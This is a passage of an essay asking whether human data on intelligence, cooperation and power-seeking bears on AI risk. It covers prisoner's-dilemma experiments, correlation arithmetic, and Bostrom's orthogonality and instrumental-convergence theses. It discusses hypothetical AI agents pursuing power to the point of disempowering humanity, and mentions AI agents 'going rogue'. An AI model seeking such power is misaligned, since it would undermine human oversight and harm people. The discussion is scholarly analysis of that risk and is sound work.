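# What human data shows about intelligence, cooperation and power-seeking

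## The claims made from human data and how to test them

Psychologists have measured differences in mental ability for more than a century. Economists, criminologists and leadership researchers have compared the test scores with whether people share money with strangers, break the law, manipulate colleagues or win office. Researchers disagree about whether very capable AI agents would try to gain power over people. AI agents are AI systems that take actions over many steps to pursue a task, rather than only answering a question. People on every side of the dispute now cite the human findings because humans are the best-documented intelligent agents.

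Some argue that more capable people are more cooperative and law-abiding, and that more capable machines will be too. The web essay *golden rule and agi* bases this argument on studies that link higher ability with altruism and moral reasoning. It also makes the bolder claim that treating others well is the best policy, and that only smarter beings discover this.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador offer a different reassurance. In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, they argue that intelligence brings no drive to dominate and write that people who seek positions of power are "rarely the smartest among us". LeCun remains unworried after recent incidents of AI agents going rogue (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*).

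Others answer that humans, the most intelligent species, dominate all the rest. An opinion article in the Taipei Times (2024) described this as the "gorilla problem", in which the ancestors of gorillas gave rise by chance to a lineage with bigger brains that then marginalised gorillas. GZERO Media (2025) summarised Geoffrey Hinton's more general view that smarter things tend to be in charge of dumber things.

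### Wish, conduct and success

These arguments conflate three relations that need separate tests. The argument from cooperative people is about how abler people behave when they stand to gain by cheating, stealing or deceiving. LeCun and Zador's remark is about the desire for power. The gorilla comparison is about whether the abler party gets its way, whatever its initial aims were.

A finding about who wants power, who gets it, or who acts honestly when unsupervised may be very weak evidence about the other two. A surgeon who doesn't want authority may still end up running the hospital because colleagues keep asking, while someone who craves office may never win a vote. Either of them might be honest or corrupt when nobody is checking the accounts.

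The gorilla comparison also differs from the other arguments because it compares species, while they compare people. Relations at one level need not hold at another. For example, the fastest typists often make the fewest mistakes, yet any one typist who speeds up will make more. So even if the cleverest humans turned out to be the meekest, that would not explain humans' position among the animals, and human dominance over gorillas is not evidence about who gains power in a parliament. In *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, the essayist Mike Brock (2026) asks which properties of the animal people are attributing to the software, and wants an account of how a machine's accomplishments would turn into power over people who may oppose it. That seems fair, since the comparison shows that a large gap in ability can go with a large gap in power but does not identify the mechanism.

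Across nine studies with 3,895 participants, Myers and Everett found in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (2026) that people who are told an agent is highly intelligent also expect it to be more moral. Four pilot studies asked only about machines. In each of the other five, some participants read about a machine called OmegaAI and the rest about a man called Tom. The expectation held even when the researchers told participants to take "intelligence" strictly as the ability to achieve whatever goal the agent has. Participants then expected a more intelligent agent to understand moral norms better, which is reasonable, but they also expected it to care more about avoiding harm. In one experiment, the agent suddenly became more intelligent, and participants expected a larger increase in caring from the machine than from the man. These results don't show that the expectation is false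 of people, but they do mean that its popularity is poor evidence for it.

Several kinds of evidence bear on conduct. In a repeated game, the same partners play many rounds of an experimental game, so a player who cheats can expect retaliation later. How much that matters depends on the continuation probability, the chance after each round that another will follow. In a one-shot game, the partners meet only once, so the prospect of later reward or punishment can't explain generosity. Comparing the two kinds of game helps separate shrewd self-interest from concern for the other person. Crime records and surveys provide evidence of how people act when more is at stake and the police may catch them. Studies of moral reasoning test whether people can work out what is right. They are evidence about conduct only when the researchers also observe what the same people do.

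Research on the dark triad (Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, three callous or manipulative personality traits) provides evidence about both conduct and the wish for power, because the questionnaires cover willingness to use people and appetite for status and control. The most direct evidence on the wish for power comes from measures of the power motive, a person's wish for influence or control as such, which psychologists measure separately from whether the person obtains any. Researchers measure success by income, offices held and leadership emergence, which means being chosen or recognised as a leader rather than leading well. How people behave once they hold power counts as conduct.

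### Ability and power

People who do well on one kind of mental test, such as vocabulary, tend to do well on others, such as continuing a number series or completing an abstract pattern. Cognitive ability, or intelligence, is what is common to performance on these varied tests. Psychologists usually express it as IQ, on a scale with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15. About two thirds of people score between 85 and 115, and about one in fifty scores above 130. Many studies use a substitute for an IQ test, such as a school exam, an army entrance test or a few minutes of puzzles.

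An IQ score shows how a person compares with others of the same age. A score of 140 therefore does not mean twice the intelligence of a score of 70, and the scale has no obvious meaning for a mind outside the human range.

Writers on AI tend to use the word "intelligence" differently. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose two theses frame much of this debate, takes it to be roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general" in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The two notions overlap, since doing well on IQ tests also takes planning and inference. But no IQ test involves getting your way against an opponent who is trying to stop you.

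Power here means the capacity to get one's way across many situations, through resources, position or control over others. Power-seeking is acting to gain or keep power, whether for its own sake or as a means to something else. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Once AI systems become more intelligent than humans* thinks people mostly pursue money and position as a means to admiration, comfort or a job well done. The commenter compares this to poisoning ants in the kitchen, which people do because the ants are in the way, not because they have an instinct to do it. If the commenter is right, a questionnaire on the love of power would miss much power-seeking.

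### What the orthogonality thesis does and does not imply

Bostrom's first thesis, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. For example, a highly intelligent agent could have counting grains of sand as its final goal. Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very unintelligent system may be unable to hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

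*Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* (Dung, 2024) argues that a highly intelligent agent with a silly or wicked goal would usually have no reason to change it, even if it knew what morality requires and could revise its goals. Someone whose aim is for their football team to win has no reason, given that aim, to start supporting the other side. This argument works for an agent with one fixed final goal. But humans have many goals, often vague and sometimes conflicting, and Bostrom notes that people let their goals drift and occasionally change them on purpose, as when somebody decides to have a child and expects to come to love it.

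*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) raises a more basic objection by denying that intelligence and values separate so cleanly. What an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so evolved intelligence already includes values. This may well be true of every animal that has lived, and it would explain why certain goals and abilities keep occurring together, but it doesn't show that other pairings are impossible. How much this matters also depends on the version of the orthogonality thesis. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes a strong form, in which almost any pairing is possible in any given environment, from a weak form, in which each pairing is possible in some environment. Its counterexamples apply only to the strong form.

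Neither form of the orthogonality thesis predicts a zero correlation between intelligence and goodness among humans. The thesis is about which combinations can exist, while a correlation describes how often they do exist in some population. For example, an adult of any height can have any native language, but native Dutch speakers are taller than average. Myers and Everett likewise call the thesis fully compatible with a positive correlation in practice. A study showing that clever people are kinder would therefore not refute Bostrom, nor would finding no difference vindicate him. Bostrom treats all human minds as a small, tight cluster within the space of possible minds. If so, a pattern among humans might reflect how that cluster happens to lie.

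The thesis is also less contested than the heated debate suggests. LeCun and Zador hold that intelligence provides the means to a goal but not the goal itself, which is close to Bostrom's own premise. Hinton, who expects machines to surpass us, told an audience in 2026 that "there's a lot more to a being than intelligence" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The 'godfather of AI' says we're not just creating new beings*). They disagree about what an agent with an arbitrary goal would do.

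### Instrumental convergence, and how much power is useful

Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals would find some of the same means useful, including power. The usual illustration is a human stranger. Even if we know nothing about what the stranger cares about, we can guess that they would rather be healthy and rich than ill and poor, because health and money help with nearly everything.

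From "useful" to "pursued" is a further step, and the philosopher David Thorstad thinks that many writers take it too quickly. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims of rising strength:

- certain things, such as power, would help with a wide range of goals;
- a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things;
- they would pursue them to a degree that, if successful, would permanently disempower humanity.

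Money would serve many of Thorstad's aims, but Thorstad says this does not imply a willingness to rob a bank, even with no risk of being caught, because other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law also matter. Human data can provide evidence on the middle claim as it applies to humans, by showing how often people pursue power that would be useful to them and what they will do to others to get it.

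Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to make the idea precise. The paper considers an agent whose preferences over outcomes are drawn at random, with no outcome favoured in advance, and which always chooses what best serves those preferences on average. A goal is convergent, roughly, if such an agent is more likely than not to pursue it. Tarsney finds that power qualifies on several definitions, but also proves that in many situations no definition that makes power a convergent goal can rank all of the agent's options, because one option is better for some purposes and another for others. A judge and a banker, for example, each have powers that the other lacks, so we often cannot say which post a power-seeker would take without knowing what that person wants. The thesis that power is a convergent goal yields firmer predictions for agents with a good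 chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, but hardly any human ever has such a chance.

Bostrom's account suggests a pattern to look for in people. The more intelligent an agent is, the more likely it is to recognise the means that would serve its ends. If no other factors mattered, more intelligent people should pursue power more readily wherever it would serve their ends. Bostrom also gives reasons why it might not. Gathering resources takes effort, and competitors of similar strength may already hold the resources worth having. There are therefore at least two ways to interpret a finding of no link between intelligence and ambition. More intelligent people may see the advantages of power but be held back by other things they value, or pursuing power may not be worthwhile for most people in ordinary life.

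### Reading a correlation

Most of the human evidence comes as a correlation, written r, a number from -1 to 1 that shows how closely two measures rise and fall together. For example, suppose five people with IQs of 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120 play ten rounds of a game and cooperate in 5, 3, 6, 4 and 7 of them respectively. Their distances from the average IQ are -20, -10, 0, 10 and 20, and their distances from the average number of cooperative rounds are 0, -2, 1, -1 and 2. Multiplying each person's two distances and adding the results gives 50. The correlation is this total divided by the square root of the product of the two sums of squared distances. Those sums are 1,000 and 10, so r = 50 / √(1,000 × 10) = 0.5.

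By the standards of this field that is large. Yet among the ten possible pairs of these five people, the abler one cooperates more in only seven. For large populations there is a formula for the same comparison. If both measures follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, then the chance that the abler of two randomly chosen people also scores higher on the outcome is

0.5 + arcsin(r)/π

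with the arcsine in radians. The reasoning is geometrical. Subtract one person's two scores from the other's, and plot the pair of differences as a point on a plane. The abler person also has the higher outcome whenever the two differences have the same sign. Rescale the plane so that the cloud of possible points is round, and every direction from the centre becomes equally likely. The regions where the signs agree are then two opposite wedges, whose width depends only on r, and their share of the full circle is the formula above.

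| Correlation (r) | Abler of two random people scores higher | Person with IQ 130 scores higher than person with IQ 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.05 | 52% | 53% |
| 0.10 | 53% | 56% |
| 0.27 | 59% | 65% |
| 0.50 | 67% | 79% |

At a correlation of 0.05, the abler of two people scores higher less than 52% of the time. At 0.27 the figure is 59%, a real tendency with many exceptions. When the correlation is negative, the abler person usually scores lower, so at -0.20 they score higher only 44% of the time. An insurer with a million customers can make money from an edge of 52 to 48, but that edge is almost useless for judging a single stranger. The percentages are only a rough guide when the outcome is far from bell-shaped, as with criminal convictions, since most people have none.

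Small correlations are also hard to distinguish from chance. In a sample of 100 people, an observed r of 0.05 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about -0.15 to 0.24, and it takes roughly 1,500 people to distinguish a correlation of that size from zero. A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many earlier studies, therefore usually deserves more weight than any one of them, but pooling doesn't correct errors that the studies share.

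### How a correlation can mislead

Confounding occurs when a third factor affects both measures and creates or distorts the link between them. Family wealth may buy a better education, which raises test scores, and also give a teenager less reason to steal. Confounding may also affect an example from Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist whom Dung cites. He has pointed out that very few great scientists supported the Nazis and that most outstanding researchers soon left Germany and Austria, which might suggest that intellect brings moral insight. But many of those who left were Jewish, and the regime had driven them from their posts, so they had reasons to oppose it that were unrelated to their ability.

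Range restriction means that a sample contains only part of the spread found in the population, which usually makes a correlation look weaker than it is. If the true correlation is 0.27 and a university's students vary in IQ only half as much as the public does, a study of those students will find about 0.14. The problem is most extreme when the evidence has no spread at all. For example, the essay *Solace* cites the psychologist Linda Silverman's account of gifted children who defend classmates from teasing and worry about world hunger as a reason for hope about superintelligent machines. Because that account covers only gifted children, it cannot show that they do these things more than other children.

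Measurement error is the gap between a score and what it is meant to measure. Random error pulls correlations towards zero. With a good ability test (reliability 0.9, where 1 would mean no random error) and a rough measure of behaviour (reliability 0.5), a true correlation of 0.27 shows up as 0.18. Error related to ability is worse, because it can shift the result in either direction. For example, if clever offenders escape arrest more often, police records will make clever people look more law-abiding than they are.

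Comparing siblings or twins within a family removes some of the confounding. Two brothers share parents, a home and usually a neighbourhood, so if the abler brother still offends less, none of those can explain the difference. Something that affected only one of them still might, such as a head injury or a bad set of friends. Genes might too, because ordinary siblings differ in about half of the genes that vary between people. Comparing identical twins removes almost all of that genetic difference. But because siblings resemble each other in ability, random error makes up a larger part of the measured gap between them. If a link shrinks within families, this error may be part of the reason.

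## Cooperation in repeated games

Much of the evidence that more intelligent people cooperate more comes from the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each of two players earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn less if both defect than if both cooperate. *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2016) uses a version in which each player earns 48 points if both cooperate and 25 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 50 and the cooperator 12. The players choose at the same time and cannot talk. Defecting earns a player 2 more points against a cooperator and 13 more against a defector, so a player who cares only about points should defect in a one-shot game.

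### When cooperation pays

In a repeated game the partner can retaliate. Suppose the partner will cooperate until the first defection and then defect in every later round. Defecting now brings 2 extra points but costs 23 points (48 minus 25) in each round that follows. If the continuation probability is δ, the expected number of further rounds is δ/(1 − δ), so cooperating is at least as profitable when

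23 × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2

which works out at δ ≥ 0.08. Even an 8% chance of another round is enough, provided the player is certain how the partner will react.

Players in an experiment can't be certain which strategy a stranger is following. Most people's choices in this game fit one of a few simple strategies. Someone who plays "always defect" never cooperates. A "grim trigger" player cooperates until somebody defects and then defects in every later round, like the partner just described. A "tit-for-tat" player cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move.

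Call all the rounds that two partners play together a match. At a continuation probability of 0.75 a match lasts four rounds on average, and at 0.5 it lasts two. A player can then expect these totals:

| Player's strategy | Partner's strategy | Expected points at 0.75 | Expected points at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | Grim trigger | 192 | 96 |
| Always defect | Grim trigger | 125 | 75 |
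| Grim trigger | Always defect | 87 | 37 |
| Always defect | Always defect | 100 | 50 |

At a continuation probability of 0.75, choosing grim trigger over always defect gains 67 points if the partner also plays grim trigger (192 minus 125) and loses 13 if the partner always defects (100 minus 87). A player who thinks the partner plays grim trigger with probability p, and otherwise always defects, should therefore prefer grim trigger when 67p is at least 13(1 − p), or when p is at least 13/80, about 16%. At 0.5, the possible loss is still 13 points, because a grim trigger player cooperates with a defector only in the first round. But the possible gain falls to 21, so p must be at least 13/34, about 38%. The same thresholds hold for tit-for-tat, which earns the same totals against these partners.

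Universal defection is also stable. If everyone else in the room always defects, a grim trigger player loses 13 points in every match and learns to abandon that strategy. Two groups of strangers with identical payoffs can therefore end up with universal cooperation in one and universal defection in the other, and the experiments test whether intelligence affects which outcome a group reaches.

### Groups sorted by test score

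Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) recruited 792 people across all versions of their study, most of them students at the University of Warwick. On the first day, participants took a Raven test, in which they picked the missing pattern in each three-by-three grid from eight options. Two days later, those who had scored above the median played in one session and the rest in another. The researchers did not tell them the basis of the split, and only one or two of the about 100 participants they asked afterwards guessed that it was intelligence. Within a session, each player met a new anonymous partner for every match and earned real money for every point.

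In the main experiment, 130 students played at a continuation probability of 0.75, with 66 in the high-scoring sessions and 64 in the low-scoring ones. Both groups cooperated at about the same rate at first, and their behaviour was statistically indistinguishable for roughly 20 rounds. Cooperation then rose to between 80 and 90% in the high-scoring groups but stayed at about 40% in the low-scoring ones.

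The design accounts for part of this gap. Each student played only with partners from the same half of the score range, so a small difference in how one person played changed how the next partner played, and the effect built up. Because students in the same session influenced one another, the data are closer to eight observations, one per session, than to 130. The same pattern appeared when the researchers looked at the sessions one at a time, so a single odd session does not explain it.

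The higher-scoring students did not cooperate more from the start, as they should have if they were simply nicer. When the researchers later asked some students whether they cooperated because it was right or because it felt nice, the two groups gave similar answers. The strongest evidence comes from another 110 students who played the same game at a continuation probability of 0.5. Cooperation was low in both groups and mostly flat or falling, and the advantage of the high-scoring groups largely disappeared. The exception was one of the four high-scoring sessions, which moved towards cooperation. This is not very surprising, because cooperating is worthwhile if the chance of a cooperative partner is at least 38%, and a few trusting players can shift a whole session.

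In Kawamura and Tse (2021), *Intelligence promotes cooperation in long-term interaction*, participants played a repeated public goods game, in which each member of a group can contribute to a common fund that benefits everyone. The abler groups cooperated more than the less able groups when the probability of another round was high enough for cooperation to be profitable, and less when it was not. This result is even harder to reconcile with the idea that abler people are generally nicer. In this experiment, they seem to have acted on what was profitable, which sometimes meant contributing less.

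Defection also worked against the low-scoring students' own interests at Warwick. Proto and colleagues estimated that, in the last five matches with a continuation probability of 0.75, always defect accounted for 44% of play in the low-scoring groups and 4% in the high-scoring ones. In the low-scoring groups, a player who always defected could expect about 29 points a round, against 36 for one using grim trigger or tit-for-tat. High-scoring groups also played faster and completed more matches, but this explains only part of the difference in defection. At equal experience, always defect still accounted for 43% of play in the low-scoring groups and 21% in the high-scoring ones.

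### Games without a temptation

The researchers suspected that the trouble was in weighing a gain now against a larger loss later. They formed this idea after seeing the results of the prisoner's dilemma, so they could not use those results to test it and chose other games instead.

One game was the stag hunt, in which two players who both choose "stag" earn 48 each, a player who chooses "hare" earns 25 whatever the other does, and a player who chooses "stag" alone earns nothing. When both choose stag, neither can gain by switching, even for a single round. High- and low-scoring groups both settled on stag early and stayed there.

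In the battle of the sexes, two players earn nothing unless they coordinate on one of two outcomes. One outcome gives 48 to the first player and 25 to the second, and the other gives the reverse. The fair solution is to take turns, which is awkward to arrange without talking. The high-scoring and low-scoring groups coordinated about equally often and earned about the same, but the high-scoring groups took turns more often, by over ten percentage points, so ability helped players find the fair arrangement. Once a pair had begun to alternate, though, low scorers kept to it about as reliably as high scorers.

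The researchers also had 104 students play a modified battle of the sexes with a compromise worth 48 points to each player. Either player could get 52 by breaking the compromise. With this temptation restored, the gap in cooperation returned. High-scoring groups compromised more and more often over the session, while low-scoring groups did so less and less.

These comparisons rule out several simple explanations, because low scorers who were confused by the screens, bored or hostile to strangers should have done badly in the stag hunt as well. The games differ in other ways too, and 102 people played both the stag hunt and the battle of the sexes, which is not a large sample for showing that a difference is absent. Still, the gap appeared in some games and not others, as the researchers had predicted.

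### How small errors undo cooperation

Their explanation draws on what psychologists call goal neglect, in which a person can state a rule but fails to apply it at the right moment. In one standard task, people read out the letters on one side of a screen until a plus or minus sign indicates which side to read next. People with lower test scores more often ignore the sign, even though they can repeat the instruction if asked.

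Proto and colleagues counted a defection in the prisoner's dilemma as an error if it came immediately after a round in which both players had cooperated. At a continuation probability of 0.75, such a defection gains 2 points and risks an expected 69 (23 points in each of three further rounds), so it is hard to justify as a calculated move. These errors occurred in about 2.5% of the rounds that followed mutual cooperation. The corresponding rates were 7.4% in the compromise game and under 1% in the stag hunt. Lower scorers made clearly more of these errors in the prisoner's dilemma and the compromise game, where players have a temptation to defect. The difference was not significant in the stag hunt and was marginal in the battle of the sexes.

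An error rate of a few per cent matters because it compounds. In a four-round match, two players make eight choices between them. If each slips 2% of the time, the chance that neither slips during the match is 0.98 to the power of 8, or 85%. At 10%, it is 0.9 to the power of 8, or 43%.

The effect of a slip depends on the players' strategies. Between two grim trigger players, one slip ends cooperation for the rest of the match, and both earn 25 points a round from then on. Two tit-for-tat players instead take turns defecting, because each copies the other's previous move. They average 31 points a round each until another slip breaks the pattern or the match ends.

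Errors make trying to cooperate less valuable. In a match with a 0.75 chance of continuing after each round, two grim trigger players who never slip can expect 192 points each. If each slips 2% of the time while cooperating, they can expect about 180, and at 10% about 150, compared with 100 for two players who always defect. To prefer grim trigger, a player needs at least a 16% chance of a cooperative partner when nobody slips, 19% when players slip 2% of the time, and 30% when they slip 10% of the time. Frequent errors in a group therefore give its members a reason to stop cooperating, which may be how a small difference in carelessness led to the gap between 44% and 4%.

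In an article for LSE, the researchers call goal neglect a conjecture, which seems the right word. Lower scorers more often break off profitable cooperation, but a student who deliberately took two points without thinking ahead would make the same choices as one who forgot the plan. Response times give the conjecture some support. Players in the high-scoring groups took noticeably longer to defect than to cooperate, as if they had to interrupt a habit of cooperating. In the low-scoring groups there was little difference.

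Moghaddasi Kelishomi, Sgroi and Sofianos (2026), in *Rationality and Cooperation*, tried to separate intelligence from consistency. They had participants make 25 choices about dividing points between two accounts, only one of which would pay out, and measured how closely the choices fitted a single set of preferences. They then grouped people by this score for the same prisoner's dilemma. The most consistent quarter cooperated more and earned more. Consistency was only mildly correlated with Raven scores. More consistent people seemed better at carrying out their strategy, while more intelligent people seemed better at working out how to respond to their partner's last move. Some of the effect attributed to intelligence in earlier experiments may therefore come from a kind of self-discipline that a Raven test measures only indirectly.

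### Personality

Personality, rather than intelligence, could also explain differences in cooperation. Another Warwick experiment used the same game, with a continuation probability of 0.75, but split groups by agreeableness or conscientiousness, using personality questionnaires instead of Raven scores. Agreeable people are trusting and considerate, and their groups initially cooperated about ten percentage points more. The difference became small with experience, because the less agreeable groups learned that cooperating earned them more.

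The more conscientious groups cooperated less, particularly in one session. The 122 students in these sessions differed from those in the first round. When the researchers broke conscientiousness into its parts, they found that cautiousness accounted for the effect. A cautious player defects to avoid the risk of earning only 12 points, even when the odds favour cooperating. In sessions with a mix of people, the effect of conscientiousness was smaller and not statistically significant.

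Proto and colleagues describe both personality effects as temporary and intelligence as the only trait that mattered in the long run. This fits their data on agreeableness. But their game favors this conclusion, because players have dozens of matches in which to learn that the kind choice is also in their own interest. Much of life offers fewer chances to learn, and in one-shot games the kind choice differs from the self-interested one.

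### Mixing high and low scorers

People usually live among others whose test scores differ from their own. *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2022) reports a later experiment at the University of Heidelberg, in which 214 people played the same game with a 0.75 chance of another round. About half played in groups separated by score, as before, and the other half played in groups that mixed high and low scorers.

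The separated groups behaved much as they had at Warwick, although the low-scoring groups reached higher cooperation. Over the first 20 matches, the low-scoring groups cooperated about 22 percentage points less than the mixed groups, and the high-scoring groups about 10 points more. In later matches, the high-scoring groups no longer cooperated significantly more than the mixed groups, while the low-scoring groups remained about as far behind. Mixing therefore helped low scorers considerably and hurt high scorers somewhat, mostly early on. Average earnings across all participants were higher with mixing.

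Low scorers seem to have learned from the other players in their group. They chose an action that did not fit their apparent strategy about 7.1% of the time in separated groups, but only 4.2% of the time in mixed groups. A person's error rate evidently depends partly on whether the other players make a sensible strategy easy to recognise and keep to.

After a round in which they had cooperated and their partner had defected, high scorers in mixed groups were less likely to cooperate again than high scorers who played only with each other. The researchers call a strategy lenient if it does not answer a single defection with a defection, and forgiving if it returns to cooperation after punishment. By these standards, always defecting is the harshest of the usual strategies, followed by grim trigger, tit-for-tat and always cooperating.

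To explain the shift, Proto and colleagues built a model of a large population whose members gradually move towards whichever strategy pays best against the current mix. They distinguished two kinds of error:

- an error in action, where a player knows what the strategy requires but does something else;
- an error in transition, where a player loses track of the strategy, for example by forgetting that the partner's last move calls for punishment.

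When errors are very rare, tit-for-tat does well against grim trigger because a pair can recover from a mistake that would otherwise ruin the rest of the match. As errors become more common, this advantage shrinks and more starting mixes lead to a population that always defects. Always-defect is the best reply to itself at any error rate, so it never dies out, and at high enough error rates it is the only strategy left.

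The data broadly fit the model. High scorers in separated groups made the fewest errors (2.8% in action and 1.5% in transition), low scorers in separated groups made the most (7.1% and 2.7%), and mixed groups fell in between. The use of harsh strategies followed the same order. But the method assigns each player the best-fitting of four strategies over five matches and counts any behaviour that strategy doesn't explain as error, so a player who sensibly changes strategy halfway looks error-prone. Always cooperating also fitted high scorers less often in mixed groups (56%) than in separated ones (66%), but this may partly reflect whom they met. Always cooperating, tit-for-tat and grim trigger look the same until a partner defects, and high scorers in mixed groups met more defectors. The drop in cooperation immediately after a partner's defection is better evidence of harshness because it doesn't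 have this problem.

High scorers mostly did not use their advantage to exploit the others. In mixed sessions at Warwick, the high-scoring half earned more at first, but the two halves' earnings converged as low scorers learned to cooperate. Players gain little by exploiting a partner who retaliates, so this result is better evidence about the game's incentives than about the players' scruples.

Other researchers have replicated the core findings. *Intelligence and strategy choice in indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma games* (2025) is a close replication of the Heidelberg study, with enough participants to have a 99% chance of detecting effects of the original size. Like the original, it found no correlation between intelligence and cooperation in the first round. More intelligent people were again more likely to cooperate conditionally, and they made fewer errors in carrying out their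 strategy. The paper does not list the benefit of mixing groups among its three replicated findings, so the evidence for that benefit still comes mainly from the original team's experiments.

Results from related games are similar. *Leadership under the shadow of the future* studies a game in which a leader contributes to a common fund before the rest of the group. More intelligent leaders were less likely to free-ride on others' contributions, and more intelligent followers were less likely to use grim trigger. In simulations based on the strategies people had chosen, more intelligent groups contributed and earned more.

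### When players know who is abler

In all of these prisoner's dilemma experiments, the players knew nothing about one another's ability. Outside the laboratory, people usually form some impression of how clever the other person is. *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens when players have information about each other's intelligence. Its 430 participants took a Raven test and then played a repeated game. In half of the conditions, the screen showed each player their own score and a narrow range containing their partner's, so both could see who had done better.

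A hundred of the participants played the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as before and a continuation probability of 0.75. Disclosing the players' scores reduced cooperation. Players who could see that they had the higher score were about 12.5 percentage points less likely to cooperate in the first round, and the wider the gap in scores, the less they cooperated. They apparently doubted that their partner would understand the game. Their own first-round earnings did not change significantly, while their partners earned about 2.3 points less.

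The less able partners' reaction is less clear. Their first moves suggest slightly less cooperation under disclosure, particularly when the gap in ability was wide. But estimates of their strategies over whole matches suggest that they became more cooperative, perhaps because they trusted the more able player to see the benefit of cooperating. The study included only six sessions of the prisoner's dilemma, too few to rely on either result.

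Another 170 people played the battle of the sexes, in which each player prefers a different outcome. When the preferred outcome was worth 48 and the other one 25, players who knew they were abler than their partner pressed for their own preferred outcome about six percentage points more often. Many participants had middling scores, so they were sometimes the abler partner and sometimes the less able one. Lambrecht and colleagues found that the same person pressed harder when facing someone who had scored lower. This makes it unlikely that clever people are just pushier by temperament, and knowing that one is the abler player seems to matter in itself.

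Pressing for their preferred outcome didn't work very well for the abler players. Less able players reached their own preferred outcome less often, but abler players did not reach theirs more often, because pairs failed to coordinate more often. When the researchers cut the payoff for giving in from 25 to 12, the abler players stopped pressing and tended to concede, perhaps because they expected more resistance. Here too, abler players were more attentive to what the other player was likely to do, and whether this made them generous or pushy depended on the payoffs.

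The same kind of student who sustains cooperation rates of 80 to 90% with anonymous partners of similar ability trusts less and demands more when told that the partner is less able. This is a mild form of domination, over a few cents in a laboratory, but it complicates the findings from the anonymous games.

### From universities to nations

Before any of these experiments, the economist Garett Jones looked for a link between intelligence and cooperation in older studies. In *Are Smarter Groups More Cooperative?* (2008), Jones gathered repeated prisoner's dilemma studies from many American universities and compared each cooperation rate with the university's average score on the SAT, a college entrance exam. According to Proto and colleagues, cooperation rose by 5 to 8% for every 100 SAT points. They consider this broadly consistent with their own findings but point out that students at different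 universities differ in many other ways, any of which might explain the pattern. For example, students at selective universities tend to come from richer families and may be more used to dealing with trustworthy strangers.

Even if intelligence is the cause, comparing universities does not show how much an individual's own intelligence matters. Suppose 100 extra points on a student's own score raise that student's cooperation by 1 percentage point, and 100 extra points on the average score of everyone else in the room raise it by 5, because better partners make cooperation safer. Universities whose average scores were 100 points apart would then differ in cooperation by 6 percentage points, while two students in the same room with scores 100 points apart would differ by only 1. In the experiments with separated and mixed groups, low scorers cooperated much more when some of their partners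 were high scorers, which suggests that real behaviour is somewhat like this example.

Jones later extended the argument to whole countries, most fully in the book *Hive Mind* (2015). A country's average test score predicts its prosperity much more strongly than a person's own score predicts that person's wage. Jones argues that this is because people benefit from the intelligence of those around them, and that more intelligent populations save more and are better at sustaining cooperation, including among the politicians and officials who deal with each other repeatedly. The Heidelberg experiment gives this some support on a small scale, because low scorers there earned more when grouped with higher scorers.

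The national figures are much weaker evidence. The psychologist Richard Lynn and the political scientist Tatu Vanhanen compiled the best-known collection. For many countries they relied on a few small, unrepresentative samples, and for others they had no data and estimated scores from neighbouring countries. In 2010 the psychologists Jelte Wicherts, Conor Dolan and Han van der Maas reviewed the studies from sub-Saharan Africa and estimated an average IQ of about 80, whereas Lynn and Vanhanen had put it below 70. Errors that mainly lower the scores of poor countries make the correlation between test scores and wealth look stronger than it is.

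International school tests have better samples, but they don't establish the direction of causation. Schooling and good nutrition raise test scores, and rich countries provide more of both. Average scores in many countries rose substantially during the twentieth century as living conditions improved, far too quickly for genetic change to explain the rise. Countries also differ in their courts, police and history of war and conquest, all of which affect whether people benefit from keeping agreements. In the laboratory, raising the continuation probability from 0.5 to 0.75 turned high-scoring groups from frequent defectors into reliable cooperators. Populations of equal ability could therefore cooperate at very different rates if their countries differ in how often people expect to meet again and in what happens to those who cheat.

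## Generosity when cooperation does not pay

In a repeated game, a kind player and a self-interested one often make the same choice, so the cooperation of the more able students at Warwick is weak evidence that they cared about their partners. Anonymous one-shot games are a better test. In such a game, a player who understands the rules and still gives up money must have a motive other than money, such as kindness, a sense of fairness or a wish to look good to the experimenter.

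Researchers mostly use a few standard games. In the dictator game, one player decides how to divide a sum of money with another, who has no say. In the trust game, the first player can send money to the second. The experimenter multiplies whatever is sent, and the second player decides how much to return. A selfish second player returns nothing, but a selfish first player may still send money in the hope of getting more back, so the second player's choice is the better test of motive. The public goods game from the last section has a one-shot version, in which members pay into the common fund only once. The experimenter increases the fund and shares it equally among everyone in the group, including those who paid nothing.

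*Personality and Prosocial Behavior* (Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet, 2020) reports that people behave quite consistently when they play the same game twice, with correlations of about 0.70 to 0.80. The correlation between different games is only about 0.40. Someone who gives generously in a dictator game may contribute little in a public goods game, so studies that use different games can easily disagree about who is generous.

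### Selfish players with high scores

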